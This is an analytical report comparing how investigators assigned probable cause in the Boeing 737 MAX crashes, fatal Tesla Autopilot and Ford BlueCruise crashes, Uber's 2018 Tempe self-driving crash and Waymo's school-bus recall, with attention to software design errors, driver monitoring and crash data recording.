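Earlier 737 flights also suggest that a false stall warning is usually survivable. Boeing had records of 27 cases between 2001 and 2018 in which the stick shaker activated during or shortly after take-off. According to KNKT, the crews returned to the airport in 18 cases, diverted in three and continued to their destination in five, and the outcome of one is unknown. One of the five was the Lion Air flight to Jakarta, on which MCAS also activated. The other cases are imperfect comparisons because the records may cover different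 faults, but they make it hard to argue that the warning alone would have brought down Flights 610 and 302.

The Ethiopian crew also used Boeing's recommended remedy, switching off the electric trim 38 seconds after the first MCAS command, while warnings sounded and they pulled hard on the control column. By then the stabiliser was so far nose-down that they could not recover by hand. More training might have helped them trim before using the switches, but a design that compared the two sensors could have prevented the problem.

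An airline cannot assume that all its crews will perform like test pilots. Some will be inexperienced or tired, and some will choose the wrong checklist first, but a manufacturer can change the software once for the whole fleet. Regulators acted on this reasoning when they grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months while Boeing changed the aircraft.

### What a software-only cause leaves out

Critics of the Ethiopian report mostly accept that mistakes in design and certification created the conditions for the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* treats this as long established, but adds that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance played an even greater role. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked in safety at Delta Air Lines and Airbus, regretted that the investigation had not explored why the crew failed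 to take effective action. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, he says ignoring other factors means missing important safety lessons.

These lessons would remain useful even if Boeing removed MCAS, because birds will still hit sensors and other pilots will face a stick shaker seconds after take-off. The BEA's questions about thrust, the autopilot and an overwhelmed first officer apply to any of those pilots. Its point about the document system also applies, because an airline that cannot tell whether its pilots have understood one bulletin will have the same problem with later ones.

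The flight to Jakarta is the best evidence for this side. Its crew had the same faulty sensor and no more information about MCAS than the crew of Flight 610, yet they used the cutout switches and landed safely. KNKT thought the captain's knowledge of the recent sensor replacement may have helped him work out which instruments to distrust. The off-duty pilot had also warned the crew that the aircraft was diving.

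If the captain had written a full log entry that night, the engineers and the next crew could have learned about the stabiliser. That was probably the last good opportunity to keep the aircraft on the ground. A cause statement about MCAS would not lead anyone to improve how pilots report faults.

Both sides have a good case because they are answering slightly different questions. The software explains why a faulty sensor led to a crash on two aircraft of the same type, and the Ethiopian board was right to put it in the probable cause. But a board whose only purpose is to prevent accidents also needs to explain why one crew coped and two did not, and its statement doesn't do that. The Indonesian report shows that a board can include the crews and the mechanics without excusing the manufacturer. However, its list of nine entries is unranked, so readers have to work out for themselves that MCAS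 turned a false stall warning into repeated dives.

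## Driver-assistance crashes: Tesla Autopilot and Ford BlueCruise

Boeing's safety case for the 737 MAX depended partly on pilots correcting its software within seconds. Partial driving automation depends on the driver to supervise it constantly, and manufacturers say so in the owner's manual. When such a car crashes, the NTSB can therefore point to a driver who was responsible for preventing it. The statement of cause begins with the car's steering in only one of the five fatal crashes under partial automation described here.

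### Who is driving at Level 2

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both, but a person must watch the road the whole time with either. From Level 3 up, the system monitors the road while engaged. At Level 3, a person must still take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system can handle any problem within its operating limits without a person taking over, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was meant for these higher levels.

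The SAE levels describe how the work of driving is divided between car and driver, not how well the car does its share. The NTSB explains in its report on the Ford crashes that, under SAE's standard, a Level 2 system is expected to miss some objects and events. A Level 2 car that fails to detect a parked lorry may therefore still meet the definition, because the driver is responsible for noticing it. The driver's main task becomes supervising a system that usually steers well.

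The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people's attention fades when they have little to do but monitor automation. The agency uses the term "overreliance on automation" when someone uses an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations it was not designed for. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 cars as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. Overreliance is a lapse by the driver, but differences this large suggest that design and marketing affect how often it happens.

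### Three Tesla crashes

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on a highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming lorry turned left across its path. The car struck the semitrailer and the Tesla driver died, according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*. He had used Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Investigators calculated that he had at least 10.4 seconds to see the lorry and react, but neither he nor Autopilot changed the car's speed.

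The crash near Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 was very similar. According to the NTSB, a Tesla travelling at 69 mph hit the side of a semitrailer that was crossing the road at about 11 mph. The impact sheared off the roof and killed the driver, and the car coasted for another 1,680 feet (510 metres).

On 23 March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane in Mountain View, California. The car was following another vehicle at about 65 mph where an exit split from the highway. CollisionWeek (2020) reports from the car's stored data that it began steering left about 5.9 seconds and 560 feet before the crash, into the gore area, the paved triangle between the diverging lanes. The car detected no hands on the wheel from then until it hit a crash attenuator, a barrier meant to absorb an impact. The driver died, and the NTSB found that he had probably been playing a game on his phone.

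The three statements of cause place Autopilot in different positions:

| Crash | Probable cause, in the NTSB's order | Contributing factors |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | The lorry driver's failure to yield, then the car driver's inattention due to overreliance | Autopilot's design, which permitted long periods of disengagement |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Autopilot steering the car into the gore area, then the driver's lack of response due to distraction and overreliance | Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver |
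| Delray Beach, 2019 | The lorry driver's failure to yield, then the car driver's inattention due to overreliance | Autopilot's design, Tesla's failure to restrict where drivers could use it, and NHTSA's failure to check for such safeguards |

Neither statement of cause for the crossing-lorry crashes mentions that the car failed to detect the lorry. For Williston, the NTSB addressed this in a finding. It found that the system was not designed to identify the crossing lorry and could not do so, according to New Equipment Digest. This is a design error, as on the Cambrian line. Goldin's summary of the announcement, *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*, does not mention detection in the cause.

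For Mountain View, the NTSB put the car's action first and said it was "due to system limitations". The ATSB used similar wording for Qantas Flight 72, "limitation in the algorithm", and in both cases the computer gave a command that started the accident. The car at Mountain View steered itself towards a barrier, which an ordinary car does not do. At Williston and Delray Beach, the car kept going and hit a lorry, as an ordinary car with an inattentive driver could have done.

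That is a reasonable ground for treating the crashes differently, though it assumes the driver would have been equally inattentive in an ordinary car. If Autopilot's reliability led the Williston driver to stop watching, the system contributed to the crash well before the lorry appeared. The NTSB acknowledged this by naming Autopilot's design as a contributing factor.

After Williston, the NTSB also asked six manufacturers to stop drivers from using partial automation on roads it was not designed for. Tesla continued to rely on drivers to follow its instructions, and the Delray Beach crash happened less than two years later.

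### The empty driver's seat in Spring, Texas

Some crashes that people attribute to automation do not involve it. On 17 April 2021 a Tesla left a residential street in Spring, a suburb of Houston, hit a tree and caught fire, killing both men inside. Rescuers found nobody in the driver's seat, which suggested that the car had been driving itself.

According to Fortune (2023), the NTSB found instead that the driver had apparently moved to the back seat after the crash. His impact with the front airbag had deformed the steering wheel, which indicated that he had been sitting behind it. Autopilot could not have been in use because the street had no lane lines.

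The NTSB gave the probable cause as excessive speed and loss of control, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines. The statement does not mention automation, and in this case the omission is correct. A code for "automation involved" would need evidence that the system was on, because a count based on early news reports would have included this crash.

### How BlueCruise responds to a stopped car

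Ford's BlueCruise combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. On highways that Ford has mapped and approved, drivers may take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph. A camera on the steering column monitors where they look. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that works alongside BlueCruise.

Ford programmed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. The system counts a vehicle as stationary if the sensors have never detected it moving. Signs, overpasses and bridge supports can look like parked cars at long range, and a car that brakes suddenly for a bridge endangers the traffic behind it. Ford warns in the owner's manual that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but does not mention the 65 mph cutoff there.

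Emergency braking has no such speed limit for vehicles ahead, but it activates only when the camera and radar data together indicate a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence for a stationary car at night and at high speed.

Ford therefore knew that neither system was likely to stop the car in these conditions. It had a good reason to avoid false alarms. But its decision left the driver as the only reliable protection against a stopped car, which made the monitoring camera especially important.

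The camera system issued an alert if a driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance back normally reset the timer. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five and never receive an alert. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 530 feet each time the driver looked away.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 p.m. a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70. It ran into a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered to avoid the crash.

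The road was straight and lit, and a driver could have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds before reaching it at the Ford's speed. Shortly before the crash, a Chevrolet driver had changed lanes to avoid the same stopped car. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment, but the NTSB could not determine why he had stopped.

The Ford driver told police that he was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before impact, he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road reset the monitoring system's timer, and the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It had issued alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. The NTSB used these alerts and the last five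 seconds of data to estimate that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

Ford could have measured attention differently. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates car safety, now expects a system to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver would have exceeded this limit. Euro NCAP's current protocol is newer than the car, so Ford did not break it, but it shows what a better monitor could do.

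### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing the drivers of the two stopped cars, who were outside or getting out of them.

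This car's BlueCruise module recorded what the camera and radar had detected:

| Time before impact | Vehicle detected ahead | Confidence, from 0 to 5 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | Moving, 233 feet away and to the right | 0 | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | None | 0 | None |
| 0.4 seconds | Stationary, 49 feet away | 0 | None |
| 0.2 seconds | Stationary, 26 feet away | 0 | None |
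| Impact | Stationary | 0 | Warning requested in the last 0.2 seconds |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis, whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars and lost control. The system first registered the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact. Emergency braking did not activate because it required a confidence level of 5, which the detection did not reach. The NTSB thought the detection probably came from radar alone, because the camera had not identified a threat.

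Braking immediately at 1 g, roughly the most the car's tyres could manage on a dry road, would by then have slowed it by only about 9 mph before the collision. The important failure was that the system had not detected the Elantra earlier, when braking could still have made a large difference.

The driver's eyes were open and facing forward, and the monitoring system classified her as attentive. But a photograph the system took two seconds before impact showed her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a driver in the same position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system recorded him as looking at the windshield. The NTSB concluded that she had probably been using her phone, although it could not examine the phone.

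She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. A laboratory later found THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, in her blood.

### How the NTSB divided the causes

For both crashes, the NTSB ruled out the mechanical condition of the Ford, the weather and the road. It found that the probable cause of each was the driver's failure to respond to the stationary vehicle or vehicles ahead. It attributed the San Antonio driver's failure to distraction caused by overreliance on the driver-assistance system. It attributed the Philadelphia driver's failure to alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction caused by overreliance on the system and misuse of it.

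The contributing factors differ more. For San Antonio, the NTSB listed the stopped car's position and the "inability" of Ford's partial automation, including emergency braking, to detect and respond to the car. For Philadelphia, it listed the driver's speed and Ford's poor integration of its speed control system with BlueCruise.

This speed control system, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, can adjust a car's speed to the posted limit. Drivers could use BlueCruise without it, or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB inferred that the system was off in the Philadelphia crash because the car was going 27 mph over the limit. If it had been on at the most permissive setting, the car could still have entered the 45 mph work zone at 65 mph.

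The Philadelphia statement does not mention the car's failure to detect the Elantra in time, which is odd because investigators had direct evidence of that failure. In San Antonio, they did cite such a failure, even though the module had recorded nothing. They relied on other modules, which showed no request for emergency braking.

The NTSB does not explain the difference, but speed is one plausible reason. The NTSB found that the Philadelphia car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help at 45 mph, so it may have treated excessive speed as the reason they did not help. The Genesis may also have hidden the Elantra until very late. Even so, the system failed to respond in both crashes, and only one of the two statements of cause includes that failure.

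The word "inability" is also imprecise. It fits the sensors' limitations, but Ford's engineers chose to keep the cruise control from slowing for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph. Both Fords were going faster than that, so even if the sensors had identified the Honda or the Elantra in time, the cruise control would not have slowed the car, and the drivers would have depended on emergency braking.

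The NTSB judged that the collision avoidance systems probably could not handle these conditions, based on existing test protocols and Ford's account of its sensors. None of the protocols involved approaching a stopped car at such a high speed, and the NTSB did not test its judgement directly.

A new federal standard will require emergency braking systems to avoid hitting stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph and to activate at up to 90 mph. Most new cars must comply by September 2029. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would still hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. The inability to respond to stationary vehicles at highway speeds was therefore a limitation of these cars, and regulators expect later designs to do better.

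### Ford's claim that nothing was defective

After the NTSB's meeting, a Ford spokesperson told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a report carried by the Texas broadcaster KVIA. Ford also said it would take the recommendations seriously.

Ford's statement is fair if "defect" means a component failure. The NTSB found no preexisting mechanical defects in either car and did not attribute either crash to a broken sensor. But the statement leaves out design errors. The NTSB found that Ford's monitoring system did not effectively reduce distraction and could register a driver looking at a phone as looking at the road. It also listed "implementation deficiencies" in BlueCruise, including that drivers could turn off emergency braking and could use hands-free mode in work zones with reduced speed limits.

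The finding on mechanical condition could mislead readers in the same way. It rules out a fault in the car's hardware, but not a contribution from its software. A police officer who ticked "no vehicle defect" for either crash would be using the term in its usual sense, and the resulting database entry would not mention the system's design. NHTSA, which can order recalls, was conducting its own investigation of BlueCruise in March, according to Carrier Management (2026).

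### What the cars recorded

Investigators could reconstruct the dives of Qantas Flight 72 because its flight recorders had captured the whole flight. For the two Fords, investigators had only short, incomplete records from several modules.

- **Airbag module:** it recorded five seconds of data before each crash, including speed and braking. Federal rules specify what such recorders must store, but do not include partial automation.
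- **Driver monitoring module:** it recorded five seconds of gaze data and one photograph in each car.
- **BlueCruise module:** it recorded two seconds before the Philadelphia crash and nothing in San Antonio.
- **Data sent to Ford:** the main continuous record ended five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and contained none of the Philadelphia trip.

The NTSB could not determine why the San Antonio module failed to save its data. Ford suggested that a loss of power might have been the cause, but the car's hazard lights were flashing after the crash, so it still had some power.

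Because of the two-second limit, the Philadelphia data began when the Genesis was already moving out of the way, so investigators could not tell when it had changed lanes or how long the Ford driver could have seen the Elantra. At her speed, she could have seen about five seconds ahead on that road, but the Genesis may have blocked much of the view. The NTSB still concluded that she had adequate opportunity to respond. The evidence better supported its view that an attentive driver travelling at 45 mph would probably have had enough time.

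Ford also had to retrieve and decrypt the data. The NTSB stated that without Ford's help, neither NTSB investigators nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. An officer filling in the automation fields on a crash form would have had to rely solely on the driver's account.

### Late notification and missing reports

The NTSB learned of the San Antonio crash 19 days after it happened and of the Philadelphia crash after 30 days. In the second case, a state police officer had asked one of its investigators whether the board had experience with BlueCruise.

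Ford also learned of the crashes late. It found out about the San Antonio crash after two weeks, when the driver posted on an owners' forum that Ford staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB. The Philadelphia car had automatically called the emergency services, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was active.

These delays matter because the federal crash database depends on what manufacturers know. Under a Standing General Order that NHTSA issued in 2021, a manufacturer must report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the event. These include crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is involved. The deadline runs from when the company learns of the crash. Ford reported the San Antonio crash the day after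 learning of it, so it met the deadline even though NHTSA had heard nothing from the company for two weeks.

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine other manufacturers reported fewer than 10 each. Tesla's cars may crash more often under partial automation, but they also transmit crash data automatically, which was the source of 83% of the company's reports. A ranking of manufacturers by these totals would therefore partly reflect how well each one finds out about crashes.

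The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not include all Level 2 crashes or all the factors behind them. It recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that meets the reporting criteria.

### Nine years of recommendations on data

The NTSB had identified the recording problem after Williston. In 2017 it asked the Department of Transportation to define what data investigators need about automated control systems. It also asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new cars and to require manufacturers to report, in a standard format, crashes and miles driven with these systems on.

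By 2020 the NTSB considered the response to all three recommendations unacceptable. The 2021 reporting order met part of what the NTSB wanted but did not require cars to record anything. In 2024 NHTSA extended the recording period for ordinary crash data from 5 seconds to 20, but again did not add data on partial automation. NHTSA planned another rule that might have covered automation, then dropped it in 2025.

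In March 2026 the NTSB closed the three recommendations as "unacceptable action" and replaced them with a single new one. The new recommendation asks NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to record whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts the driver received and whether any part had a fault. The NTSB classified the response to it as unacceptable from the start.

The European Union has moved faster. Since July 2024, all new passenger cars there must record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for 30 seconds before a crash. Those systems include adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, so the record effectively covers Level 2 systems.

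The minimum list in the new American recommendation omits what the sensors detected, the system's confidence, and the command it gave. If a car recorded only that BlueCruise was on, with no alerts or faults, investigators would not know that the system had registered the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact. The 2017 wording was broader in this respect because it covered the frequency and duration of control actions.

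### The case for naming the driver first

The drivers had accepted the job of watching the road, and other drivers managed it in the same conditions. The Chevrolet driver in San Antonio avoided the Honda with a quick lane change. The Genesis driver in Philadelphia also avoided the stopped cars, although she then hit the barriers. If the NTSB had put the automation first, it would have treated a missed hazard as exceptional, when Level 2 systems are expected to miss some. It might also have encouraged other drivers to believe the car was responsible.

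The argument is strongest for the Philadelphia crash. The driver was drunk, probably using a phone and going 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, which would be dangerous in any car. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case still had no trial date when Newsday reported on the NTSB's findings.

The San Antonio crash is harder to judge. Police saw no signs that the driver was intoxicated, and he was less than 5 mph over the limit. He was looking at directions on the car's own screen, and the monitoring system treated his brief glances at the road as sufficient. The NTSB had good grounds to put his failure first, since he spent only about one of the last five seconds before the crash looking ahead, and to name the system's limitations as a contributing factor.

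However, none of the NTSB's six new recommendations is for drivers to pay more attention. Three went to NHTSA, two to Ford and one to the Department of Transportation. The NTSB thinks warnings to drivers have limited effect and prefers designs that keep them engaged. The headline of its news release, NTSB (2026), is about overreliance, but most of the text is about weak oversight and poor monitoring.

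A statement of cause can identify the last person who could have prevented a crash, while the recommendations address whoever can prevent the most future crashes, so the two can differ without contradiction. Problems arise when someone uses only the first words of the statement. "Driver's failure to respond" would equally describe a driver who fell asleep in a car without driver assistance, so a researcher looking for problems with partial automation would have no reason to open the file.

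### The 2026 crash near Houston

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran into a brick house in Katy, near Houston, at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026), the driver told authorities he was using a driver-assistance system. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the system was not engaged at the time of the crash because the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. He said the car had reached 73 mph.

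Both accounts could be partly true. A driver may switch on a system, override it with the accelerator and still believe it is controlling the car. Investigators would need to know when the driver pressed the pedal, what the car displayed and whether the system was still steering. The federal reporting order would cover the crash if the system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it was off by then.

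The NTSB opened an investigation on 24 June, days after NHTSA had started its own, and the woman's family has sued Tesla. The board said it would examine the driver's engagement and performance as well as the automation's performance. It promised a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report with a probable cause in 12 to 24 months, so mid-2027 at the earliest. Until then, the claim that the driver overrode the system rests on Tesla's interpretation of its own data.

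## Self-driving cars: the Uber crash in Tempe and Waymo at school buses

The drivers in the Tesla and Ford crashes were using cars that anyone could buy. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a car meant to drive itself, with a paid operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, carry no operator, so when they began passing stopped school buses in 2025, investigators could not attribute the failure to a driver.

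### From first detection to impact

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), it was travelling at about 44 mph at 9:58 p.m., on a lit street with a 45 mph limit. The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

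| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
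| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and held off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Until the last moment, the car had been slowing only for a right turn ahead on its route.

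### Why each new label erased the last

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle's usual goal was to follow its lane. The system assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary.

Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but without that history the prediction usually went back to "stationary". When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the predicted path was still wrong, because the system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would continue along it and pass beside the car.

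Ladkin (2019) noted in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that with this design the software could not apply a rule that anything moving into the car's path is a danger. Working from a press account of the findings, Ladkin thought a decent process for identifying hazards would have caught the problem.

Classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian would have helped only partly. The system assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk, and she was about 380 feet from the nearest one. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

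Uber knew that people crossed roads in such places. Its operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered these pedestrians, and the company's training covered the hazard, but Uber had not prepared its software for a pedestrian like Herzberg.

### The one-second delay

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g or changing the braking very abruptly. The 0.71 g limit was about three-quarters of the maximum braking that police later found the car could achieve on that road. When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when it began.

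Uber introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. But the car travelled about 60 feet during that one-second delay. Afterwards, the system applied its maximum permitted braking only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

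These rules worked badly together because an emergency, by definition, required braking beyond the system's limits, and a second later it would usually require even more. Unless the hazard eased during that second, the system would not brake hard in the situations that most needed it.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its driving system was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real results might have been worse. Ladkin considered it defensible to turn off one of two overlapping safety systems, because engineers would otherwise have to analyse every way they might interact.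 But Ladkin suggested using different frequencies instead, which Uber did after the crash.

The failure was in the design. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and investigators found nothing wrong with the car's brakes, tyres or lights.

### What reached the statement of cause

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again with about one second left.

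The NTSB's statement of probable cause is her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors are:

- Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, or inattention to automation that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three to a poor safety culture.
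- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- The Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

Some of the software's design decisions appear among the numbered findings, but none appears in the statement of cause:

| Design decision | In the findings? | In the statement of cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an object's history after a change of label | Only the result, that the system could not classify Herzberg or predict her path | No |
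| Giving pedestrians away from crosswalks no goal | Only the same result | No |
| Suppressing braking for one second | No | No |
| Not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable | Yes | No |
| Switching off Volvo's emergency braking | Yes | No |

The statement mentions the driving system once, as something the operator failed to monitor. The phrase "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures" indirectly covers all five decisions, but it is so general that it could also describe a company that had never inspected its brakes. The statement leaves out that the car detected Herzberg more than five seconds before hitting her, which is in the report.

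### Why the board put the operator first

Uber's system was still in development. The NTSB reasoned that such systems are bound to make mistakes, and that classifying objects is hard for all of them, so safety depends on the layers of protection around the software. The board found that Uber had removed several of these layers. Besides switching off Volvo's braking, it had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely watched the videos from the cameras that recorded operators. The operator was the last layer, and the board calculated that if she had been attentive, she would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

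This reasoning also explains why the recommendations cover safety plans, outside review of those plans and a safety management system at Uber, but not changes to the classification software. Uber had already rewritten that software by the time it resumed testing in December 2018, and other companies' software would have different flaws. A lesson about layers of protection is probably more useful for preventing the next crash than one about how Uber's software labeled objects.

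Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, agrees with almost all of the board's analysis but finds its conclusion astonishing. Green argues that Uber had far more time and knowledge with which to prevent the death, and objects that even the list of contributing factors omits the driving system. Green says the board uses "probable cause" for whatever came last before the accident, which is usually a person. A former Uber employee similarly told Hawkins (2019), in *The world's first robot car death was the result of human error*, that Uber had dozens of chances to save Herzberg's life while the driver had one.

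Uber's procedures required the operator to watch the road constantly, with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. This weakens the part of Green's argument that says she could expect the system to ask her to take over in good time.

The board showed that an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash, but the same kind of evidence suggests that better software could have prevented it too. In a simulation, Uber's revised software predicted Herzberg's path correctly, started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

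Mistakes were to be expected from a system still in development, but also from its operator, so their predictability doesn't settle the matter either. The board called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency, and she had driven that route 73 times under automation. She broke Uber's rule against using a phone, while the software did what Uber had designed it to do, but that difference is closer to a judgement of her conduct than an explanation of the crash.

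The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, opened the meeting by calling the inappropriate actions of both the driving system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", Uber's safety culture, according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). The statement he and his colleagues adopted was less even-handed, since it puts the operator's actions first and leaves out the driving system's.

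Readers took away different messages. Hawkins's headline reduced the crash to human error, though the article also described the failures of Uber and the regulators. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety*, which drew on the technical files that the board released before its meeting, described "a cascade of poor design decisions". An association of city transport officials praised the board for its attention to systemic causes, in NACTO's *NTSB Finds Inadequate Safeguards in Place for Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Across U.S.*

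### Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped at a side street beside such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its far side while students were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that no safety operator was in the car. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened a defect evaluation on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

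Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. It said it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December. It had designed its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include school buses. This caused no known trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

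In this design error, as with the Airbus A330's 1.2-second memory, engineers made one part of a program dangerous by changing another. The rule against obstructing buses was reasonable, but in these situations the software gave it priority over staying still.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. Since Waymo owned every car and had finished the update before it decided on a recall, the recall documented a completed repair and no car had to go back to a garage.

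### A defect is not a cause

The NTSB investigates why an event happened, while NHTSA's defect investigators assess whether a product has a safety defect and whether the manufacturer has fixed it. A defect applies to a whole group of products and can exist without an accident. Waymo reported that 100% of its recalled vehicles had the defect, although most had presumably never passed a school bus illegally.

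This category suits software better than a statement of cause in one respect, because the recalled item is the software itself and the form lists the affected releases and the decision that went wrong. No such form seems to exist for the Tempe car. NTSB investigators searched the recall database a year after that crash and found nothing relating to the vehicle.

But the manufacturer writes the description, and the account ends once there is a remedy. The "Description of the cause" field on Waymo's form is blank, but the mechanism appears under the description of the defect, so little about the software is missing. Waymo does not explain on the form why its testing did not catch the change before release. A board would be expected to ask about that, as RAIB did on the Cambrian line.

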